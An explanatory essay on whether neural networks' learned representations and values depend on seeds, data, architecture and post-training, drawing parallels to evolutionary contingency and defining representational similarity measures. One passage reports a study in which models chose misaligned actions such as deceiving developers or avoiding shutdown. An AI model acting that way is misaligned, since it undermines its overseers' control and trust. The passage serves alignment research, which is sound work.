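# How contingent are the internal representations and values of learned predictive systems?

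## What it means for a learned representation or value to be contingent

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that developers train to predict text. Training starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time until the predictions are good. Suppose a developer trains the same network twice on the same text, starting from different random weights. The two trained networks will differ in almost every weight, but both will produce grammatical sentences and will have learned many of the same facts. It is much less obvious whether they will form the same concepts, give the same answers to hard questions, or show the same preferences when a user asks them to choose.

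Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues ran this experiment on a modest scale in *PolyPythias* (2025). They compared ten training runs at each of five network sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all on the same collection of English documents. Each run used a different random seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the text. Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same from run to run, except for two runs at the largest size in which training became unstable. The amount of grammatical and semantic information that a simple classifier could extract from the networks' internals was also similar across runs. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, so two runs could have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Their agreement settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the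 agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for networks this small.

### Prediction, representations and post-training

Text reaches a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training objective is to make the average of

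$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

as small as possible, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_t$ for the token that did come next and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. This quantity, the loss, is large when the network gave the true token a low probability. Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces it. For each batch of text, the training program calculates the direction in which a change of weights would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step that way. The PolyPythia runs took 143,000 such steps. An image network can learn in a similar manner, by predicting a masked patch of a picture from the rest. A predictor, in this sense, is any network trained by gradient descent to predict parts of its data.

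The network processes its input through layers of artificial neurons. For a given input, each neuron takes a numerical value, its activation, and the vector of activations at one layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the standard picture, in which a language model's vector for "dog" lies near its vectors for "pet" and "furry" and far from its vector for "molasses". Vectors from two different models cannot be compared this directly, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the vector but none of the network's outputs. At the level of single neurons, a representation therefore always depends, trivially, on the accidents of the training run. Researchers instead compare relations between vectors, such as whether "cat" lies closer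 to "dog" than to "jellyfish" in both models.

Developers call the prediction phase pretraining and its product a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why a network learns so much from such a simple objective. A network needs some procedure for multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and some model of a man's ambitions to continue a story in which he and his friend want the same job. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers feed it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and use fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what they want.

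### Contingent on what?

To call a trait of a network contingent is to claim that it could have come out otherwise. The claim is incomplete until one adds what would have had to differ. A trait is contingent on a factor X if it would have come out differently had X been different, with everything else held fixed, and it is robust to X if it would not. (Biologists argue over a question of the same form, which Stephen Jay Gould put as a replay of the tape of life.)

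Whether a language model's political leaning is contingent depends on which factor is varied. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that majorities of Democrats and Republicans answer differently. They varied the share of training answers that followed the Democratic majority from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of ten. They measured the model's agreement with that majority as $n_D/(n_D+n_R)$, where $n_D$ and $n_R$ count the model's answers that match each party's majority. The score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the mixture. Two base models from other developers followed the mixture in much the same way. The leaning is therefore contingent on the post-training data about as strongly as the scale allows, and largely robust to the choice among the three base models.

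For a trained network the main factors are these:

- the starting weights, which come from a random number generator;
- the data order, meaning which examples arrive together and when;
- the corpus, the body of data itself, including who produced it;
- the architecture, the layout of layers and connections, with which one can count the network's size;
- the objective, for instance predicting the next token or a masked patch;
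- the modality, such as text, images or sound;
- post-training, both its data and its method.

Most comparisons change several of these at once, as the PolyPythia seeds did with starting weights and data order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separate these factors in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using pairs of models that share data order but not starting weights, pairs that share starting weights but not data order, and pairs that differ in corpus, size or architecture. Whether starting weights or data order matters more seems to depend on the trait. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the influence of different kinds of text at each stage of training is slightly more sensitive to data order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds the two factors equally influential. Neither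 affected accuracy on data like the training data, but on unfamiliar kinds of data either could shift accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme case.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination. The resulting bias profiles grouped by pretrained model rather than by dataset. On a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random labels. The ordering is clear, although the clusters are rather faint. But the two pretrained models differ in both corpus and architecture, so the experiment traces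 the biases to pretraining without showing which of these differences is responsible. The contrast with political leaning is also less sharp than it looks, because Liu and colleagues trained directly on the opinions they measured, whereas general instruction data has no particular bearing on framing effects.

How much one factor matters can itself depend on how the others are set. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured this for image classifiers, which predict a label for each picture. They varied the overall scale $\sigma$ of the starting weights and defined "initialization memory" as

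$$\max_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_s[m(\sigma,s)]\;-\;\min_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_s[m(\sigma,s)],$$

the gap between the best and the worst scale on some measure $m$ (here, accuracy on new pictures) after averaging over seeds $s$. With plain gradient descent, batches of 128 pictures and a low learning rate, the gap reached 26.5 percentage points, although every one of those networks fitted its training pictures almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 left it essentially unchanged. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap to about 4 points under otherwise equal conditions, and a well-tuned standard recipe reduced it to zero. Contingency on the starting weights is thus a property of a whole training procedure. A finding that some trait "does not depend on the seed" holds for recipes like the one in the experiment, and modern recipes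 happen to be of the forgetful sort.

Some regularities, by contrast, persist across very different models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of language models with three architectures, two English corpora and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Three simple quantities accounted for up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. The models also passed through the same phases in the same order. These are coarse traits, however, and whether training runs count as having the same outcome depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a study of how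 one small model's internal structure develops, found the same large-scale layout in four training runs with different random seeds, including a distinct cluster for spacing tokens, but that cluster formed by a different route in two of the runs.

### The structure that matters for alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. The learned structure that matters for alignment includes concepts such as harm, honesty and human approval, and the preferences that guide a model's actions. It also includes what the model encodes about the kind of thing it is and how such things behave. Much of what a network learns, such as how to encode plurals, has little bearing on alignment.

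A network represents a value if its activations carry enough information about it to describe or predict what someone who has that value would do. It holds the value if a preference of that kind guides the network's own behavior.

A base model that can continue a speech by Barack Obama and a story about a miser represents the values of both, but this does not show that it holds the values of either. A model's picture of itself is hard to classify as something it only represents or something it holds. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Their explanation is that the network draws on the human characters in its pretraining text when it produces the Assistant's words. If so, the model's picture of itself is contingent on the corpus, although an anecdote about one model cannot establish this.

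Changing the training corpus can show whether a model's values depend on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI systems. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and offered it pairs of actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. This fell to 9 per cent when about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, and rose to 51 per cent with documents about AIs that behave badly. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model still chose the misaligned action in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained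 on documents about well-behaved AIs.

Because of cost, Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they could not measure how much the seed alone would change these numbers. The large drop is hard to attribute to chance, since it recurred (from 40 to 6 per cent) on questions for which they had written no matching documents. The evidence for the rise to 51 is weaker, because it vanished on those other questions, and after post-training the model trained on documents about bad AIs was less misaligned than the baseline. It is also somewhat unclear what the test measures. Before post-training, the model's "choice" is its prediction of what an AI assistant would do, so Tice and colleagues speak of an alignment prior, the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour from which the model draws when it plays a given character. That prior is clearly contingent on the corpus, but it is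 less clear whether it amounts to a value the model holds.

All these corpora consist of human writing or of text from models that learned from human writing. A trait could survive every change of corpus that anyone has tried and still be contingent on human authorship. So agreement between two models trained on the same data is weak evidence about the world the data describes, because both may have picked up the same quirks. Agreement across different datasets is better evidence, and agreement between text and image models is better still. This is why the case for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that capable models of all kinds are approaching one shared representation of reality, relies on comparisons between text and image models.

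### The argument from shared structure

These distinctions bear on an argument that much safety research takes for granted. The argument is that predictors share structure because they are all trained to predict accurately and learn from the same world, that this shared structure includes what matters for alignment, and that results about one model therefore carry over to others. If this is right, a researcher can study how one freely available network encodes dishonesty, or test a training method on it, and expect the results to hold for networks she hasn't studied.

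Olah and colleagues (2020) described the idea early in *Zoom In*, an essay on image networks, and called it universality. They asked what cell biology would be like if every species had cells with entirely different organelles. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to choose a few models especially important to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues suspected that universality was true but called their evidence anecdotal, and they allowed that some lessons might transfer between models while others might not.

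Any two language models that fitted the distribution of their training text perfectly would output the same probabilities. This supports the premise that predictors share structure, and it is the starting point of *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025). Real models fit imperfectly, and their predictions do not converge steadily. The paper measures how much predictions differ between PolyPythia models trained from different seeds. The predictions first became more similar, while the models were learning little more than how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as the models began to use context, although every model was still getting better at prediction. Later they slowly converged again, faster in the larger models and not at all in the smallest. Better prediction therefore does not guarantee greater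 similarity over any given stretch of training. The trend with size favours the premise, but it comes from models of at most 410 million weights. Even identical outputs would not show that the networks produce them in the same way.

In the same measurements, the runs made similar predictions by the end of training for frequent words and for function words such as "the" and "of". Their predictions were less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which include value words such as "harm" and "honesty", and for rare words they differed more at the end of training than at the start. A high average similarity between two models could therefore come largely from grammar rather than from the concepts that matter for values. But these results don't show that the concepts themselves vary from run to run, since two networks might share a concept and still differ in how readily they predict the word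 for it.

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that every result carries over from one network to another. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a linear function that reads a concept off a model's activations, to detect deception in one network. The probe will fail if applied unchanged to a second network, even one that has the concept, because the second network's neurons are arranged differently. A suitable translation between the two sets of activations might fix this, but not if the second network lacks the concept. And a probe that transferred perfectly would not show whether the second network is disposed to deceive anyone. If that disposition is like political leaning, it may depend mostly on the network's post-training.

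## Convergence and contingency in biological evolution

Biologists have argued for decades over whether evolution would produce similar organisms if it started again, and they have tested this on a small scale by restarting evolution in the laboratory. Training a neural network only partly resembles evolution, which limits how far their results apply to neural networks.

### Replaying the tape of life

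In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the seas of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia about 500 million years old, and letting it play again. Those seas held a great range of animal body plans, only a few of which have living descendants. Gould thought survival was more like a lottery among about equally fit forms than a result of better adaptation, so a replay could have different survivors. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates. If its lineage had died out, there might be no vertebrates, and Gould doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like humans again.

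Gould had drawn on Simon Conway Morris's studies of the Burgess fossils, but Conway Morris became his best-known opponent. He had once held a similar view to Gould's. John Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) quotes his 1985 remark that, if the clock were turned back, an extinct group called the wiwaxids might have flourished in place of the molluscs. By the time of *Life's Solution* (2003), he held that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His evidence was convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar features. Sabre teeth, for instance, evolved at least five times among mammals, and carnivorous pitcher plants arose in several unrelated genera on wet, poor soils. He and others explain this convergence by proposing that physics and geometry allow only a few good solutions to a given problem, so natural selection leads very different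 lineages to the same ones.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find the catalogue of convergences impressive but point out that nobody knows how many lineages faced the same conditions as, for example, the sabre-toothed predators and evolved something else. It is just as easy to list forms that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and hominins. New Zealand has no native mammals that live wholly on land. Kiwis, flightless parrots and the now extinct moas evolved there instead of animals that look like the mammals found elsewhere.

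It is also unclear how similar two outcomes must be to count as the same. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes (a kind of lemur) both live by extracting grubs from wood. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye uses chiselling teeth and a long, flexible finger. The two animals have converged in what they do but not in their anatomy. Much of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris depends on whether one thinks function or anatomy is more important.

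### Two senses of contingency

Gould never formally defined contingency, but Beatty, a philosopher of biology, finds two meanings of the term in Gould's work. The first is unpredictability, meaning that identical ancestors in identical environments may have different descendants. This can happen because mutations arise at random and the order in which they arise affects which later ones are useful.

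Beatty's second idea is that outcomes depend causally on what came before. Whales and fish both lack legs, for much the same adaptive reasons, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a pelvis. Selection could work only on the variations that each group's ancestors provided. Beatty contrasts this kind of dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started.

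Either idea can apply without the other. Marbles on a corrugated tray roll predictably, but where each one stops depends on where it started. Small populations that start with the same gene frequencies may drift by chance to different ones. Beatty treats the two ideas as compatible and suggests a combined definition, on which earlier states are necessary for an outcome but do not guarantee it. Either idea, if correct, counts against the view that selection in a given environment leads to the same outcome from any starting point.

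### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day since then, researchers have moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose for the bacteria to feed on. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can later revive. The bacteria reproduce asexually, and all twelve populations began alike except for a neutral marker, so any other differences between them must come from mutation, chance loss and selection during the experiment. By 2018 the experiment had run for more than 65,000 generations.

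All twelve populations evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness, which Lenski's group measures by competition against the ancestor. Useful mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. *Linking genotypic and phenotypic changes in the E. coli long-term evolution experiment* reports that changes in the abundance of small molecules inside the cells were also correlated across the populations well above chance, and more strongly during fast growth than after growth had stopped. The populations also diverged. Half of them evolved higher mutation rates, and although most are about equally fit on glucose, their fitness on other foods differs considerably.

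By far the largest difference is that one population began to grow on citrate after about 31,000 generations, and it later expanded several-fold. The liquid also contains citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot take it in when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to grow on citrate by generation 65,000, although it would be highly beneficial to them.

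Growth on citrate might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might have required a mutation that could occur, or was useful, only in cells that already carried certain earlier mutations. To test these explanations, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) revived frozen cells from many points in the successful population's past and let them evolve again. If the mutation was merely rare, cells from every period should evolve growth on citrate at the same low rate. If it depended on earlier mutations, cells from later periods should do so more often.

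In their first experiment, they restarted 72 populations, six from each of twelve points in time, and grew them for about 3,700 generations. Four evolved the ability to use citrate. In the second, they spread cells on 340 plates that offered citrate as the only food, and citrate users appeared on five. The third was similar but larger, with 2,800 cultures and about $4 \times 10^{13}$ cells, and eight cultures produced citrate users. All seventeen successes came from cells of generation 20,000 or later, although about 850 of the trials had used earlier cells. The tendency for later cells to produce citrate users more often had p-values of 0.009, 0.0007 and 0.08 in the three experiments. The evidence was weakest in the largest experiment, but the combined p-value was below 0.0001.

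Some earlier change had therefore made this population more likely to evolve citrate use. Cells with that change did not mutate faster in general, and even in them the mutation to citrate use was rare. It occurred about 7 times per $10^{13}$ cells per generation, compared with about 5 per $10^{10}$ for a typical change at one position in the DNA.

Interactions between mutations make this kind of dependence possible. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if every mutation had the same effect on fitness regardless of which others were present, earlier mutations would not affect which later ones succeed. The citrate case also involved competition. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial even to the original ancestor. But early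 on, other mutations improved growth on glucose so much that a rare citrate user could not have kept up. Some of these improvements then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly beneficial again only after further mutations, and by then competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

The result also depends on how Lenski's group runs the experiment. Other researchers have since obtained citrate-using *E. coli* by selecting directly for that ability, although the selection had to be prolonged and intense. Citrate use is therefore contingent on history under Lenski's conditions, but perhaps much less so when selection favors little else.

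Selection can also erase the effects of history. Blount and colleagues review an experiment in which Travisano and others took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and fed them a different sugar, maltose. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at the start, but most of that difference had disappeared after 1,000 generations. In other experiments of this kind, however, traces of history often remained in the genes.

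### Homology, homoplasy and the lizards of the Caribbean

A similarity between two species is evidence of convergence only if it arose separately in each. Biologists call such a similarity a homoplasy, and call one inherited from a common ancestor a homology. African and Asian elephants both have trunks, but this doesn't show whether selection tends to produce trunks, because the trunk evolved once and both species inherited it.

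The point can be put in terms of probability. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that selection drives lineages towards some trait, and $S$ the observation that two species share it. The observation favours $C$ by the factor

$$\frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

For close relatives, the denominator is near 1 because inheritance alone would make them alike, so the ratio cannot be much greater than 1, however striking the resemblance. For distant relatives, the denominator may be small, and the same resemblance is then much stronger evidence.

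Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998), in *Contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards*, applied this reasoning to the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. With a few exceptions, each island has the same set of specialists, including long-legged lizards that live low on tree trunks and run down prey on the ground, slender short-legged ones that creep along twigs, and others that live in the canopy or the grass. Each type might have evolved once and spread between the islands, or it might have evolved separately on each.

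The two accounts imply different family trees. If twig lizards evolved only once, those of Cuba and Jamaica should be close relatives. Losos and colleagues sequenced about 1,400 letters of mitochondrial DNA from each species and found that, with two possible exceptions, lizards of the same type on different islands were not closely related. The best tree required at least 17 evolutionary changes from one type to another. Trees with 15 or 16 changes were not significantly worse, but the data ruled out any with fewer. *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, 2013) later found that the convergence extends to the entire *Anolis* faunas of the four islands.

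This is strong evidence of homoplasy, and it looks like four replays with nearly the same result. Gould did not accept it as a test of his idea. As Losos recalled to Hari Sridhar in *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998* (2020), Gould replied that he had been writing about the origin of animal body plans over deep time, and that these lizards were too recent and too constrained a case. The reply has some force, because all the islands' lizards descend from earlier anoles. They began with much the same body, genes and development, which may have favoured the same few variations on every island. Their independent origins show that lizards of this kind tend to evolve short legs on twigs, but not that a very different animal, such as a frog, would do the same.

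Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, directly tested how much evolution depends on its starting point. They studied the BCL-2 family of proteins, whose members differ in which other proteins they bind. They inferred the sequences of various ancestral members from those of living species and made these proteins in the laboratory. They then put each protein through repeated rounds of mutation and selection for binding preferences that had evolved in the family's actual history, with several replicates per protein.

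This design separates Beatty's two kinds of contingency. When replicates of the same protein acquire different mutations, the differences are due to chance, while consistent differences between the mutations acquired from different starting proteins reflect the proteins' history. Xie and colleagues attribute mutations to necessity when they recur regardless of the starting protein. The further apart the starting proteins were in evolutionary time, the less their evolution had in common, and over long periods history overtook chance as the main cause of sequence differences. This result supports Gould's view, but it concerns a protein's exact sequence. Selection for the same binding preference can lead to many different sequences, just as selection for extracting grubs can lead to a beak or a finger.

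### When evolution repeats itself

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species, as well as comparisons in nature. They concluded that repeatable outcomes are common when the founding populations are similar, over the timescales that experiments can reach, and when repetition means changes in the same genes rather than the exact same mutations. Convergence in nature is also more frequent than most biologists expected. But the longer lineages evolve apart, and the more their environments differ, the less able selection is to make them converge. Closely related species evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones do.

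Parallelism and contingency can occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both in the same experiments, counting a mutation as contingent if its benefit depends significantly on adaptive mutations that the population acquired earlier. Populations may acquire the same early mutations, which create the same conditions for later ones, so the outcome repeats even though each step depends on history.

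Blount and colleagues explain the pattern with an adaptive landscape, a map in which the height of each possible genotype is its fitness. Selection tends to push a population uphill. If the landscape has one smooth peak, all populations should eventually reach it, but if it is rugged, they may end on different peaks, depending on where they started and which mutations came first. As they admit, the explanation is somewhat circular, because most of what biologists know about the shape of these landscapes comes from the experiments that the landscapes are supposed to explain.

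### How far training resembles evolution

Most of this has a counterpart in training. The training data and objective correspond to the environment, low loss to high fitness, and gradient descent to selection. Ancestry corresponds to the network's architecture and starting weights, which are random for a new base model and already trained for a model being fine-tuned. The order of the data corresponds to chance events during evolution. One could test for unpredictability in Beatty's sense by keeping the starting weights and changing only the data order, and for dependence on the past by changing the starting weights. The PolyPythia runs changed both together, so the differences between them could reflect either unpredictability or dependence on the past.

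Some results on networks closely resemble the biological ones. Lenski's populations are about equally fit on glucose but differ on other foods. Similarly, networks that differ only in starting weights or data order can perform alike on familiar kinds of data but very differently on unfamiliar kinds. In both cases, the process constrains the traits it selects for and leaves others freer to vary. Das and colleagues' image classifiers also resemble the maltose experiment. A well-tuned training recipe removed the effect of the starting scale on accuracy, while plain gradient descent preserved it.

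Evolution and gradient descent produce change differently. Selection can act only on variants that happen to arise, and even a useful one may die out by chance while it is still rare. Gradient descent follows an explicit loss and adjusts every weight at once, so it doesn't depend on useful variants arising. A bacterial population may go 30,000 generations without a mutation that lets it use citrate, whereas training immediately moves a network towards any improvement that shows up in its gradient. This should make training more repeatable than evolution. But the gradient reflects only the effect of small changes. If an ability needs several components, and none of them lowers the loss without the others, the gradient doesn't push the network towards it. Whether the network acquires the ability could then depend on earlier accidents, much as citrate use did.

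Organisms also change the conditions under which they evolve. Once one species of *Anolis* lives on an island's twigs, other species there seldom evolve to do the same, probably because of competition. A fixed body of text does not change in response to the network learning from it, and one network learning a concept does not prevent another from learning it. Pretraining therefore lacks one of the main causes of divergence in nature. Reinforcement learning is closer to the biological case because the model's behaviour determines which examples it learns from next, so the effects of an early accident can grow.

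Researchers can control chance when they train networks, which makes networks in that respect much better subjects for Gould's experiment than living things. Beatty's later essay *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required* argues that Gould meant replays from an identical starting point, with chance producing the first small differences. On a computer, this chance comes from a random number generator that the researcher can reset. The same seed and the same arithmetic give exactly the same network, so the result is unpredictable in Beatty's sense only if someone chooses to leave something to chance. Developers can also save snapshots of the weights during training, which serve the same purpose as Lenski's frozen samples, and can count the runs in which a trait failed to appear. Lists of natural convergences leave out such failures, so they can't show how often a trait evolves when it has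 the chance.

Ancestry is the hardest part of the analogy. Models fine-tuned from the same base model share an ancestor, and traits can even pass between them through apparently unrelated data. Their similarities should be presumed inherited (homologies) unless someone shows otherwise. Two language models trained from separate random weights have no such ancestor. One might conclude that all their similarities arose independently (homoplasies) and are therefore better evidence of convergence than similarities between any two organisms, since all known life has a common ancestor.

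But most language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, which conveys its writers' concepts as well as facts about the world. If two models both represent fairness, each may have learned the concept because it helps predict how people behave, or picked it up from how people use the word. In the second case, the models inherit the concept through text, much as organisms inherit traits through DNA.

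The corpus can count as environment or as ancestry, depending on the claim being tested. If the claim is that any network trained to predict human text would represent fairness, the text is part of the environment, and models trained from different starting weights are proper replays. A broader claim, of the kind the convergent abstraction hypothesis makes, is that any accurate predictor of the world would represent fairness, regardless of who produced its data. In a test of that claim, the shared text acts as a common ancestor, so ten models that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

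Losos and colleagues could determine whether similar lizards had inherited their resemblance or evolved it independently, because they could trace descent through DNA separately from traits such as leg length. A concept in a language model has no comparable record of its origin, so researchers have to vary the training data instead. Even replacing text with photographs removes only part of the human contribution, because people chose what to photograph.

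## When two networks count as having the same representation

Whether two neural networks have converged depends on what we compare, as it does for woodpeckers and aye-ayes, which have similar habits but different anatomy. Two networks may give the same outputs, arrange their inputs in the same way internally, or represent the same inputs as similar but differ in how similar. Researchers have separate measures for these kinds of similarity, and some published disputes about convergence stem partly from the choice of measure.

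### Why comparing neuron by neuron fails

Swapping neurons is only the simplest of many changes that alter a network's activations but not its outputs. Take a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. It turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $h = W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2h$. Choose any invertible matrix $Q$, and replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output stays the same, because

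$$W_2Q^{-1}\,QW_1x = W_2W_1x.$$

But the hidden vectors are now $Qh$, which may be a rotated, stretched or sheared version of the old ones.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights with which such a network can solve a given task perfectly. These solutions differ in much more than the choice of $Q$. The network can also put parts of the input that don't matter for the task almost anywhere in its hidden layer, as long as the output weights cancel them. For a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy, they found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant, and the distances between those vectors are unrelated to the hierarchy.

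Networks with nonlinear neurons have fewer exact symmetries than linear ones. Swapping neurons still leaves the function unchanged, and so does scaling up a neuron's activation while scaling down its outgoing connections, for some kinds of neuron. But in simulations, nonlinear networks could also compute the same function with different representations.

### From the same geometry to the same behaviour

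The strictest useful definition counts two representations as the same if one can be rotated or reflected onto the other. The distances between all pairs of inputs are then the same in both. Conversely, if all the distances are the same, the representations differ by at most a rotation, a reflection and a shift. Progressively looser definitions require only that the distances match up to a common scale, that they have the same order, or that each input has the same nearest neighbours.

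Identity up to a linear map is also looser than identity up to a rotation, but it neither implies nor follows from having the same nearest neighbours. If an invertible matrix turns one representation into the other, every linear function of one is also a linear function of the other, so a linear probe for a given concept exists in both networks or in neither. But the matrix can stretch the space enough to change the nearest neighbours. Two representations can also share all their nearest neighbours with no linear map between them. Carrying a probe from one network to another requires something close to a linear map, while neighbours are more relevant to which things a network represents as alike.

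Two networks behave the same if they give the same output for every input, and the elephant example shows how little this can reveal about a hidden layer. Networks with the same hidden representation can also behave differently, because their output weights can differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as the special case of functional similarity in which the task is to reconstruct the input. Similarity in this sense guarantees similarity on every task that is a deterministic function of the input. The guarantee covers what later layers could compute from the representation, which may differ from what they do compute.

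### Measures of similarity

The standard scores are all computed from two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, one for each network. A researcher runs the same $n$ inputs through both networks, or $n$ pairs such as an image and its caption, with one item going to each network. The resulting vectors form the rows of the matrices, and the researcher subtracts the mean of each column. The definitions below follow *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

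Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one representation also have a large one in the other. Rotations and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged, but other linear maps do not. Directions in which the activations vary a lot dominate the score, so it largely ignores fine differences between similar inputs.

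Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation, $D_X$ and $D_Y$, and takes the rank correlation of the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S(D_X,\,D_Y).$$

RSA ignores the sizes of the distances and depends only on their order.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear function of $X$ and the linear function of $Y$ that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The usual score is the mean of these $r$ correlations, $\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$, which stays the same when either representation is transformed by an invertible linear map. A variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which activations vary little. The Procrustes distance is much stricter because it allows only a rotation or reflection $R$ to align the two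 representations. It measures the gap that remains after the best alignment, $\min_R \lVert X-YR\rVert_F$.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in $X$. It ignores everything except membership of these sets.

All these scores compare relations among inputs. *Reality and Practice* concludes that a high score supports the claim that networks share these relations, but is not in itself a reason to think the networks are approaching some ideal object behind the relations.

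A small example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose two networks each represent five animals by a single number.

| Animal | First network | Second network | Two nearest neighbours in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| trout | −4 | −40 | cat, dog |
| cat | −1 | −1 | dog, wolf |
| dog | 0 | 0 | cat, wolf |
| wolf | 1 | 1 | dog, cat |
| eagle | 40 | 4 | wolf, dog |

With $k=2$ the neighbour score is 1, the maximum. But the first network puts the trout close to the mammals and the eagle far away, while the second does the reverse, so no linear map turns one column of numbers into the other. For one-dimensional representations CKA is the squared correlation, which here is 0.18. RSA is 0.67.

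The perfect neighbour score is also less impressive than it looks, because with only five animals many neighbours match by chance. If we pair the two networks' inputs at random, the expected score is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours counted for each of the $n$ inputs. This is 0.5 in the example. Tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis commonly use $k=10$ and $n=1024$, which gives about 0.0098. A score of 0.1 would then be about ten times the chance level, although nine neighbours in ten would still differ. The chance level of CKA has no such fixed value and rises with the effective dimension of the representations.

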